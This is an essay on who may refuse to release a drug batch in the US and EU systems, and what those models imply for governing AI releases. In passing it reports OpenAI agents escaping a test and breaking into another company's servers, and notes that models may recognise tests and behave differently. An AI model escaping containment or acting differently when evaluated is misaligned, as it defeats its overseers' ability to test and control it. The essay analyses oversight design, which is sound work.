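Ranbaxy medicines backed by false data and valsartan containing an impurity reached patients largely because the people who approved them did not know about these problems. Commercial pressure is a different problem because the person making the final decision knows that something went wrong with the batch, but others in the company want to sell it anyway. The table shows what each system offers that person.

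| Question | US quality unit | EU QP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | Whichever staff the company assigns to the unit | Only someone with the legal qualifications |
| Who can overrule the refusal? | No other department, but managers can reassign the review | Only another QP can certify the batch |
| Who can remove the person who refused? | The employer, without telling FDA | The employer, which must tell the authority |
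| What do people stand to lose? | By refusing, a job or bonus. By yielding, very little in practice, though executives and the head of quality can be prosecuted | By refusing, a job or contract. By yielding, the right to practise. Executives are exposed only where national law provides for it |
| How likely is discovery? | Inspectors read the records, usually long after release, and whistleblowers can earn rewards | Inspectors can also see who certified each batch, and laboratories retest some imports |

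The first three rows favour Europe slightly, but under either system the employer can remove a person who refuses to approve a batch. The biggest difference, in the fourth row, is who bears the personal risk. European law puts it on the professional who signs, who may have no say over the laboratory's budget or the number of reviewers. American law extends it to the executives who control both, but prosecutors have rarely charged them over how a medicine was made.

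### The case for a named certifier

A manager who wants a batch released can tell each reviewer in a quality unit that the others are comfortable with it. Each reviewer can then go along, knowing that the decision belongs to the group. A QP can't share the decision this way, because one person's name goes in the register.

The QP can also tell a senior colleague that the law forbids certifying the batch, which is easier than saying "I don't think we should". A manager who keeps pressing is then asking the QP to break the law, and few managers would want to do that in writing.

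A QP who gives in to commercial pressure risks professional sanctions as well as losing their job. The Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025), which three British professional bodies share, illustrates these sanctions. The United Kingdom has left the EU, but its QP role comes from the same original directive. A professional body can strike a QP off its register, and the regulator can delete the QP's name from any manufacturer's authorisation. Certifying a batch without ensuring that the necessary checks took place counts as misconduct even if unintentional. An American quality manager has no equivalent licence to lose and can look for the same job elsewhere.

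Mike Jentsch, a QP at the contractor Sharp, told Clinical Trials Arena that a QP who knowingly certified a faulty batch would be personally liable if it harmed a patient, whereas American quality staff "don't take any legal liability". The second claim is legally wrong. The Park doctrine can apply to a head of quality, and Magellan's quality director was convicted of making false statements to FDA. But deterrence depends on what people believe, so if QPs generally share Jentsch's view of their liability, they have a reason to be careful even though private claims against them almost never succeed.

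Inspectors can also easily check compliance with a rule that requires a particular person's certification. According to *Batch Release without a QP*, Spanish inspectors found a company that had released products without its QP, and their finding appeared in the EU's public inspection database in 2018. The company had bypassed its QP, but it had to break a clear rule to do so. At Ava, by contrast, FDA could object to the wrong department signing final approvals only because the company's own procedure assigned the job to someone else.

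### Why a QP might sign anyway

QPs are employees or contractors, and the people who want the batch sold often control their pay. Clinical Trials Arena states that management can't overrule a QP. This is true of the decision to certify a batch, but a manager can ask a second QP to certify it or replace the first QP before the next difficult batch.

Contract QPs, whom small companies often use, may be even easier to replace. Under the British code, a contract QP should have a written contract, enough time on site and free access to information, but the code doesn't require the client to renew the contract. The client can let it expire without giving a reason that a tribunal could examine.

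Suppose, with invented figures, that a QP who refuses to certify a batch has a 5 per cent chance of losing their job, which would cost them €200,000 in earnings. Refusing therefore costs €10,000 on average. A QP who certifies the batch has a 1 per cent chance of being found out and suspended by the authorities, at a cost of €500,000. Certifying therefore costs €5,000 on average, so a QP who cared only about money would certify the batch.

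The authorities would have to more than double the penalty for yielding to make the QP refuse. The QP would also refuse if employment law cut the chance of dismissal from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, because the expected cost of refusing would then be €2,000. The directive provides for suspension but does little to make refusing safer. This seems like a serious gap, because the penalty for yielding is remote and uncertain, whereas an angry employer is an immediate threat.

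Most QPs presumably also care about patients and their own reputation, as do many American quality managers, so this doesn't by itself favour the European system.

### What surveys and dismissals can tell us

There is very little direct evidence about how QPs or American quality staff behave under commercial pressure. The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* asked about shortages, not pressure from managers, so it does not show how many QPs would give in to their employer. No published survey seems to have asked QPs how often a manager has pressed them to sign and what they did. A comparison would also require asking American quality staff the same questions.

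There also seems to be no public case of a QP being dismissed for refusing a batch. This is weak reassurance, because a dismissed QP may settle privately or find another job. Such dismissals may also be rare, either because managers respect refusals or because QPs seldom refuse.

The nearest case concerns a different job, that of "Responsible Pharmacist". Employment Cases Update's *Blackbay Ventures Ltd T/A Chemistree v Gahir* describes a British company that ran pharmacies and employed Gahir in that role, with a duty to monitor its compliance with the law. Gahir raised concerns and was dismissed. An employment tribunal found the dismissal automatically unfair because the company dismissed her for making legally protected disclosures. The appeal tribunal upheld that finding but allowed the company's appeal against a separate finding that she had suffered other harm for speaking up.

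Gahir's legal duties did not stop her employer from dismissing her, and employment law helped her only after she had lost the job. A QP considering a refusal would probably find that only mildly encouraging.

Pressure can also affect staff far below the certifier. *Too much pressure* (2017), from the inspectorate of the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes an invented junior analyst, Jane, who has a failing result, unreliable equipment and managers who want results. She reruns the test, replacing the failing sample with one she knows is acceptable. She is confident that nobody will question it because her manager reviews only the printed package she hands over.

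Jane is a teaching example, but Ava's analysts did something similar when they reported only the run that passed. A QP and an American quality unit would both receive a file with a clean result. Threatening the QP with suspension helps Jane only if it leads the QP to check the electronic records or make it easier for junior staff to report a failure.

### The case for a department

No individual is an expert in everything that can go wrong with a medicine. The British code reflects this by describing a QP's duties in a large organisation as dependent on "a team effort" and advising QPs to consult specialists about matters such as contamination risks and unusual test results. A department can assign both a microbiologist and a chemist to the same problem.

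A US quality unit can also withstand the loss of one member. If a company dismisses its head of quality over a rejected batch, the reviewers who found the fault are still there, and any of them can tell an inspector why the batch was rejected. If a small European manufacturer replaces its only QP, much of that knowledge may leave with the QP.

The strongest argument for the American model is that holding executives liable for violations they had the power to prevent gives them a reason to spend money on prevention before anyone has to make a difficult release decision. A doubtful batch often results from decisions that executives made months earlier, such as cutting maintenance or leaving vacancies unfilled. A QP can refuse the batch but can't authorize the maintenance or hiring that might have prevented the problem.

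Research on competition offers some support for this argument. Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, studied 939 recalls at 64 companies between 2002 and 2014. They measured competition using the Orange Book, FDA's list of approved medicines. Roddel (2018), in *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health*, reports that the study found an association between more competition and more Class 1 and Class 2 recalls, which cover products that can cause death or medically reversible harm.

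Shah told Drug Discovery and Development that companies under pressure to cut costs may hire less experienced staff, service equipment less often or buy cheaper ingredients. The study did not measure these possible causes, but all are plausible, and someone other than the certifier usually makes those decisions.

The study found an association between competition and recalls, but it does not prove that competition caused them. Products with many competitors are mostly generics, and their makers may differ from other companies in other ways that affect quality, such as running older plants or making more products on each line. The study also covered only the American market, so it can't show whether a QP would have resisted the same pressure better. It does suggest that overseeing the final sign-off on each batch is not enough to protect quality.

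### How a department can lose its power

Executives can weaken a department without ever overruling it, as the cuts to McNeil's compliance staff probably did.

A department's other weakness is that it can spread responsibility so widely that nobody really holds it. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a problem in a batch record. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 6.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the second and third sign because the first already has, the chance is 40 per cent. The batch record has three signatures either way, so an inspector would struggle to tell whether the reviews were independent.

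Large organisations also make it harder to hold executives responsible. Bentivoglio and colleagues quote a 2015 memo by Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, which acknowledged that responsibility in large companies "can be diffuse", making it hard to prove what any individual knew. The Park doctrine does not require that proof, but prosecutors prefer to pursue executives who allegedly knew something, so the problem has returned.

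Four of the seven cases that Bentivoglio and colleagues discuss involved people who dominated a business they owned or ran: Hermelin, Osborn, the DeCosters and the principals of Jensen Farms. Prosecutors sought a prison term for Osborn, whose pharmacy's medicine had caused three deaths. Bentivoglio and colleagues thought the case might be an outlier because Osborn had so much control over a small organisation. By contrast, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion in 2012 over fraud allegations and a failure to report safety data, and no executives were prosecuted.

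These cases are few, and the GlaxoSmithKline settlement was not about GMP, but they suggest that the doctrine works best where one person clearly runs everything. Executives seem to face less risk under it in large companies with several layers of management, where responsibility within a department is most likely to become unclear.

### Why counting recalls won't settle it

There seems to be no study that directly compares the quality of medicines produced under the two models. Recall counts are public, but they can easily make the worse model look better.

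Companies start nearly all recalls of medical products voluntarily, as George Ball notes in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, which leaves managers a lot of discretion. The study of competition found that competition was associated with more of the severe recalls, which managers can hardly avoid, but with fewer Class 3 recalls, which cover problems such as minor labelling errors. It is more likely that companies under pressure let minor problems go than that competition made medicines more dangerous and their labels more accurate.

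Suppose two plants each make ten bad batches. At the first, quality staff stop eight and the company recalls the other two. At the second, staff stop two and the company recalls one of the eight that reach patients. The second plant has half as many recalls but ships four times as many bad batches.

Recalls are hard to count. KV's recall covered more than 150 products, which could count as one event or as more than 150. A medicine's recall history also depends on who happened to test it. Valsartan had a clean record on nitrosamines for years because nobody was testing for them. Many factories supply both the US and the EU, so the same mistake can cause recalls in both markets regardless of who approved the batches.

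A better study would examine what certifiers did with batches that had a known deviation. Factories that ship the same product to the United States and Europe would be ideal, because researchers could compare two decisions about the same fault. The companies have these records but little reason to share them.

Countries that change systems could also provide evidence. Citeline's *PIC/S Wants To Know* reports that PIC/S, an association of 54 medicines inspectorates, asked its members outside the EU to consult on having designated staff certify batches, a part of EU GMP it had previously declined to adopt. If some countries adopt this practice before others, researchers could compare inspection findings before and after each change. The consultation is only weak evidence for the QP model, since regulators may want to align their rules to ease trade.

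### What the French pharmacist gains and gives up

France tries to fix the certifier's lack of power by making the responsible pharmacist a senior officer. Under *Article R5124-36 of the French Public Health Code*, the pharmacist takes part in management's deliberations, approves the hiring of the company's other pharmacists and must be consulted before they are dismissed. This say over staffing gives the certifier some protection against a company that wants to fill the department with more compliant people.

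But promotion can also make the pharmacist easier to remove, because an ordinary employee, though less influential, would usually have more protection against dismissal. *Pharmacien Responsable et Pharmacien Responsable Intérimaire* (2017), a guide from the profession's governing body, the Ordre national des pharmaciens, explains that the company's statutes or the appointment decision set the terms of removal. In practice, companies can often dismiss their officers at will, although they may owe damages if they do it in a humiliating way. The pharmacist can't claim public unemployment insurance for losing the post.

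Article R5124-37 of the French Public Health Code lets a removed pharmacist ask the Ordre for an opinion on whether they failed in their public health duties. The Ordre hears both sides first. Its opinion doesn't bind the courts, but it could help a pharmacist removed for being stubborn find another job. French law also protects pharmacists as whistleblowers when they report a serious risk to public health.

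French courts have expected a lot of responsible pharmacists in return. In 1992 an appeal court in Lyon upheld the criminal liability of one whose company had sold a medicine without a marketing authorisation. The pharmacist had sent management many letters objecting to the sale. The judges found no proof that the pharmacist had used the full authority of the role to get the medicine withdrawn, and noted that the warning to the authorities came two months after the medicine went on sale. The pharmacist was fined, but only the company had to pay damages.

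This means a certifier can't avoid responsibility by filing a careful written objection and then releasing the product. It could also punish someone who honestly tried to stop the release but failed. The Ordre warns that the case law is old and sparse, so it is hard to know how a court would treat the same pharmacist today.

### Adding a name to the department

The United States could keep its quality units, and their expertise, but require each one to name the person who releases each batch. This would make clear who is responsible when three people sign for a batch. It would be a fairly small change, since an individual already has to sign for batches exported under the EU's testing waiver.

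Naming the person who releases batches would not by itself make that person independent. A company could name someone junior, or replace anyone who refused to release a batch. The rule would need to copy the European duty to report a replacement, and ideally also require a report when a company gives a refused batch to someone else to release. FDA could not examine every report, but a plant that had replaced its releaser four times in a year would be a good one to inspect.

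A related problem in Europe is that a manager may ask a second QP to certify a batch the first refused. Under the British code, QPs at the same site should discuss significant differences and tell senior management if they can't resolve them. The code also suggests that a worried QP contact a professional body or the regulator. This outside contact matters more because senior managers may be the source of the pressure. A QP under undue pressure can also get confidential advice, and the professional bodies can put them in touch with an experienced QP. This support makes QPs less isolated, but it doesn't replace their income if they are dismissed.

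Neither a US employee named as responsible for batch release nor a better-supported Qualified Person (QP) would control the budget. European countries could address this by making executives personally liable for failing to give the QP adequate resources. An easier first step would be to require the chief executive to reply in writing whenever the QP asks for more staff. If the executive refused and a bad batch followed, prosecutors would have evidence that the executive had been warned. Similar evidence weakened the defense in United States v. Park.

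Better inspections would help under any of these arrangements. Ball and colleagues found that sending a new inspector to each FDA plant inspection would significantly improve the value of inspections, at a cost of less than $1 million a year. They studied medical devices, so the benefit for medicines is uncertain. But in the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, with the same penalty, would raise the QP's expected cost of signing from €5,000 to €15,000, which is more than the cost of refusing.

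### A slight advantage for the QP

The QP is probably somewhat better placed than a US quality unit to refuse a single doubtful batch when the certifier knows what is wrong with it. Under the EU model, a manager who wants the batch released has fewer people who can certify it, the QP has more to lose by signing, and a company that bypasses the QP commits a violation that any inspector can check for. This judgement is based on the wording of the rules and on reasoning about incentives, and it could easily be wrong if QPs are dismissed or replaced more often than the public record suggests.

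The QP's advantage mostly disappears when pressure builds slowly, through budget cuts or unfilled laboratory vacancies. American law targets the executives who set the budgets, but they almost never face penalties, so the law is unlikely to change many budgets. A European QP can refuse batch after batch from a neglected plant, but that means confronting the employer every week, and probably few people could keep doing that for long.

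## What each model implies for AI developers

AI developers decide for themselves whether a model is ready for release, much as drug makers decide about a batch. But no law specifies who must make that decision or gives anyone in the company the power to refuse. Instead, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make many of the most capable models, have published their own rules for testing models and deciding whether to train or release them. These safety frameworks usually set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one.

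### Who can stop a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse that decision. The advisory group, whose members are appointed by OpenAI's leadership, is like a quality unit without the power to reject.

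The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared release decisions under the policy with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took the post in October 2024. EU law similarly lets the owner of a small drug firm certify its batches.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its page on the current version does not name the person who approves a release, but it describes new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers. The trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no shares, according to the announcement that Ben Bernanke had joined them (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also designed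 the trust to elect a majority of the company's board. The trust could therefore help remove an executive who released a dangerous model, but none of the powers on the policy page lets it block a release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after an internal governance committee finds the case for its safety adequate.

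None of these documents requires a named person to sign for a model. An outsider can work out that OpenAI's chief executive makes the decision, which is more than 21 CFR 211.22 requires of a drug maker, but the chief executive is also responsible for revenue. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the advisory group and still follow the framework, whereas a drug company's chief executive can't lawfully ship a batch that the quality unit has rejected.

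Executives sometimes hold models back. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its development and delayed a release in August 2026, citing a safety review. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came at an awkward time commercially, because Anthropic had begun presenting its planned share sale to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*. But executives can also end the pauses they start. The board could overrule a decision to end one, but the law gives the safety staff no power to block it.

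### What the White House accord adds

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. Each will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

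This sounds a little like a quality unit with an inspector, but the team's job is to monitor models, and the published commitments don't give it the power to reject one. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. McNeil paid the outside expert under its consent decree too, but the plant couldn't reopen until FDA was satisfied with that expert's certificate. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

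The US government has no veto over model launches either. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days for the models most capable of cyberattacks, but gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### Whom the law penalises

Three laws do impose binding duties on developers of the most capable models. All three direct their penalties at the company.

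| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The large developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027 | The large developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The provider of the model | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

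The EU's definition of a provider can include an individual who develops a model, but a company executive is not a provider just because of the job. Executives could still face charges under general laws against fraud or false statements. None of the three laws has an equivalent of the Park doctrine.

SB 53 comes closest to the rules on quality units. It requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework, which must also explain how the developer's internal governance ensures that staff follow it. Breaking the framework is a violation even if nobody gets hurt. FDA used the same approach at Ava, the Illinois drug maker, when it held the company to its own written procedure. The weakness in both cases is that the company writes the document the regulator enforces. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

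The EU gives its regulator more power. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But the Commission does not approve each model before release, so the company still decides whether to launch.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

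The researchers gave a different account. Balesni believed that they had lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. Their letter to the company's safety oversight groups described how Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

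OpenAI has not published what the three disclosed, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but one that wants to remove an awkward safety researcher has an incentive to accuse them of the same thing. Nothing in either account suggests that the three were deciding whether to release a model, but their case is still a useful test of the third question about any certifier, which is who can remove them.

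Existing law may do little to protect a researcher who tells an outside evaluator such as METR more than the company wanted. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. It does not list outside evaluators, so the researcher would probably have to look for protection elsewhere, even if the company had invited the evaluator in. Anthropic expanded its internal policy against retaliation in early 2026, but the company itself administers that policy.

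In Europe, a manufacturer must tell the authority when it replaces its QP. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to explain the dismissals to someone who could ask for the evidence and hear the researchers' side, though it would not have decided this dispute. An AI law could also list approved evaluators among the people to whom safety staff may speak. It would need to let companies protect details that could help an attacker or a competitor, perhaps by requiring the evaluator to keep them confidential.

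### An outside review of Anthropic

Eleven days later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

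The review reflects fairly well on Anthropic's openness. The company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback but kept its conclusions. METR had agreed to the review under older terms, and Anthropic had introduced better ones by the time the review was published. Akinai (2026), a Japanese journalist, reported that from 15 October six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis.

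Anthropic can still redact confidential information, though, and it did so heavily in METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. That concern is real, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

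Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke all of its authority. Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

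The objection about authority is correct, and better access does not answer it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about another risk. An FDA inspector's adverse finding can start a process that ends in court, whereas METR can only publish its findings. But publicity matters to a company that is trying to sell shares and recruit researchers who care about safety, and an evaluator who reads internal records can discover things that a regulator without access can't.

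### A safety unit that can reject a model

The American design would require every large developer to have a safety unit with the legal power to reject a model. The chief executive could ask the unit to reconsider but could not release the model without its approval. No current AI law requires such a unit.

The unit would also need control over the thresholds. Under 211.22(c), a drug maker's quality unit must approve any change to a specification, and for an approved medicine the regulator also has a say. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in April 2026 and revised the one for chemical and biological weapons in May. It gave sensible reasons, saying that one definition was ambiguous and the other did not track the threat closely enough. But if management can change a threshold, it can get the result it wants without overruling the unit.

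AI developers also lack shared standards. FDA can tell whether a drug maker investigated a failed test because the rules require an investigation and describe what it must cover. The internal standards that companies promised for January 2027 are a start, though each company can choose its own. A government standard could begin with ordinary requirements. For example, the unit should test the version the company intends to ship and keep the result of every run, including the ones it discards. Inspectors would then have a record to check, as they did with the unofficial tests at Ava.

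American inspectors would need a legal right to enter developers' sites and read those records, because evaluators currently come in by invitation. The European Commission is better placed because it can already demand documents and access to models.

The unit would still face commercial pressure through its budget, because it needs computing power to run its tests and research teams want the same computers. Its members may also own shares in the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that the head of the unit has shares worth $5 million and that a delayed launch lowers their value by 2 per cent. Rejecting the model would cost that person $100,000, even if nobody pressed for approval. The law could require the company to pay senior safety staff in cash. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares for much the same reason.

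### Executive liability needs an offence

The Park doctrine requires an underlying offence as well as an executive with authority. Authority might be easy to prove at an AI company. OpenAI's written framework gives the chief executive the final decision, and founders still run several leading developers and may dominate them as Hermelin dominated KV.

The offence is much harder to write. One option is to make it a crime to release a model in breach of the company's framework. This would turn SB 53's civil violation into a criminal one, but it would also give executives a personal reason to promise less. There are already signs of weaker promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and that the company wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance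 framework" with nothing binding on internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Even if that is the whole explanation, the threat of prison would give executives another reason to want flexibility.

Lawmakers could also prohibit the release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk. The RAISE Act contained such a ban when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, but the later agreement with the governor removed the ban. Such a ban would be hard to combine with strict liability. If experts can't agree how large a risk is, an executive can't know in advance whether a release is criminal, and a jury would be tempted to judge the release by what happened afterwards.

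The law on adulterated drugs avoids this problem by defining the offence by how a drug is made. An AI law could similarly make it an offence to release a model without the required tests, or with an unexplained failure in its records, whether or not the model harmed anyone. Executives would be responsible for making sure that the tests were run and any failures explained. Congress or a state would have to write the offence, a regulator would have to set the tests, and inspectors would have to find violations before a disaster exposes them. The tests would have to be compulsory, because otherwise executives could best avoid liability if their companies never looked for dangerous capabilities.

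Warnings would also matter. Jurors counted the letter about the Philadelphia warehouse against Park, and an AI regulator could send its findings to the chief executive. A critical review by METR might serve as evidence that an executive knew of a weakness, but a company that can revoke an evaluator's access might then avoid such reviews.

The federal government is moving away from strict liability offences, so it seems unlikely to create a new one soon. California came closer to making executives personally responsible in 2024. Early versions of SB 1047, a bill to regulate large models, required a senior officer to sign a certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. Investors objected that founders could go to jail for failing to predict how others would use their models. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that perjury applies only to deliberate lies. Wiener was right about the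 law, but the legislature removed the perjury clause, and the governor vetoed the bill.

### What would a certifier certify?

An AI model has no marketing authorisation for a certifier to check it against. If the law required a named person to certify only that a model is safe, anyone who signed would be guessing, so honest people would refuse.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on them. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence first, so that researchers can work out what a standard should contain. This is a strong objection to certifying safety, but a weaker one to certifying facts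 about how the company reached its decision.

A certifier could reasonably sign for a narrower list:

- staff tested the version that the company will release;
- the file contains every relevant test result, including failures;
- the safeguards in the framework are working;
- someone has investigated each unexplained result;
- no threshold changed after the results came in.

The list would prevent a company from quietly ignoring a danger it had found, but not from releasing a model with a danger that nobody had thought to test for, just as valsartan's specification did not prevent contamination with NDMA.

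For this design, the law has to reserve the signature for a qualified person, require a public register, and let an authority suspend anyone who signs carelessly. The register should also include refusals, which the EU directive doesn't require, so that management can't take a refused model to a second certifier without the refusal being on record. There are no standards for the file or for certifiers' qualifications, and no authority to suspend certifiers. The AI Act gives Europe a regulator that could inspect the file, but it doesn't establish a QP role.

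Protection against dismissal, which the QP system largely lacks, should come at the same time. A fixed term with several years' guaranteed pay would cost an AI company relatively little.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) leaves this role out of its five principles for legislation, which are risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how quickly AI can be used to improve itself, and measures to pace development at the frontier. The first three would supply much of the evidence that a certifier or an inspector needs, but none of the five headings concerns personal liability or who inside the company may refuse to release a model. Mowshowitz thought a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic earlier in the autumn was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden, and Calvin argued that it set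 an enormously high bar for the government to block a model.

### Two points over the threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on 200 hacking tasks. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards before release if the model solves at least half. The model solves 104, or 52 per cent. Building the safeguards will take six weeks. A rival will launch a competing model on Tuesday, and the sales department estimates that each week of delay will cost $40 million.

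The result is uncertain because, with only 200 tasks, chance alone can easily move the score by three or four percentage points. If the model's true success rate is 52 per cent, it has about a one in four chance of scoring below 50, and so passing, on a fresh set of 200 similar tasks. Someone who can run three fresh sets and report the best one has about a 60 per cent chance of a pass. Drug laboratories call this testing into compliance, and Ranbaxy's staff at Toansa did something close to it. The honest approach is to combine all 800 results, though the margin of error would still be too wide to separate 52 per cent from 50 with confidence.

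Companies have already had disputes of this kind with their evaluators. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research took more subjective judgement than it would like. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

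**Under today's rules**, the safety team recommends waiting and the chief executive decides. Breaking the framework might cost $1 million under SB 53, compared with $240 million for the delay. The company may not need to break it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. There is a serious argument for this, because holding back achieves less if the same capability is already on sale. But each company can use the other's launch as its reason, and Annex 16 doesn't let a QP relax requirements because of a competitor's medicine.

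**With a statutory safety unit**, the model is not released on Tuesday. The chief executive can argue that 52 is practically the same as 50, and may be right, so the unit would need a rule, written before the test, for results within the margin of error. Management could still replace the head of the unit or launch the model as a "limited trial" instead of a release. The law would therefore have to define release broadly and require the company to report both the rejection and any replacement.

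**With Park liability**, the chief executive can still approve the launch but has a personal reason to be careful. If the law makes it an offence to release a model above the threshold without the safeguards, a record showing 104 out of 200 would be awkward evidence. A sensible executive would ask for the combined result and want the safety team's agreement in writing, though a less sensible one would weigh a very small chance of prosecution against a very large loss of market share. Liability would probably have more effect in the preceding year, by giving the executive a reason to have the safeguards ready before the model needed them.

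**With a named certifier**, the model can't be certified because it doesn't meet the specification. The certifier can tell the chief executive that the law leaves no choice. The cost of the delay has no bearing on the certificate, just as the hospital's nine days of stock had no bearing on the QP's. The company's best remaining option is to challenge the specification, perhaps by arguing that the 200 tasks were a poor measure of real hacking. That may be true, since the test is new and the science is young. An outside authority should hear the argument, because the people making it stand to lose $240 million.

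The certifier gives the firmest answer in this example, but only because everyone had accepted a numerical threshold in advance. If the framework's test had been whether the model gave attackers "significant" help, the certifier would have had to make a judgement while the whole company waited, under much the same pressure as the head of a safety unit.

### Where the comparison with medicines weakens

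A drug maker repeats an approved process, so if the last 500 batches were sound and every step ran as planned, the next batch is probably sound too. An AI developer often changes the data, the training method and the size of the model at once, so past releases are weaker evidence about the next. Certifying a model is therefore more like approving Huahai's new valsartan process in 2011 than releasing a routine batch. This favours giving the technical work to a department, because assessing something new takes more kinds of expertise than one person has.

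Unlike a tablet, which dissolves the same way whether or not anybody is measuring it, a model may behave differently when it can recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Honest and complete test records could therefore still mislead a reviewer.

Recalls also work differently. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, which no drug maker can do with tablets in people's homes, but withdrawal doesn't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall the model because anyone can keep a copy. It would make sense to set stricter requirements for publishing weights than for offering a model as a service, and to treat a staged launch to a few customers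 as a partial answer to uncertainty.

The largest difference is in timing, because an AI model can write code and run experiments inside the company for months before its public release, whereas a drug batch does nothing while in quarantine. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a certifier waiting to approve a public release would have been too late. In July 2026, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found regular assessments of a whole company more promising than checking one model at its public release.

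This weakens the case for copying the QP exactly. Any of the three designs would need a checkpoint before internal use, and probably another before a large training run. Anthropic's August report has a section on reviews before internal deployment, so the idea is practical. A safety unit that works with the researchers every day could cover these checkpoints more easily than an individual who only certifies the model at the end. Executive liability would also suit these checkpoints, because the chief executive has authority over the company's internal systems as well as its products.

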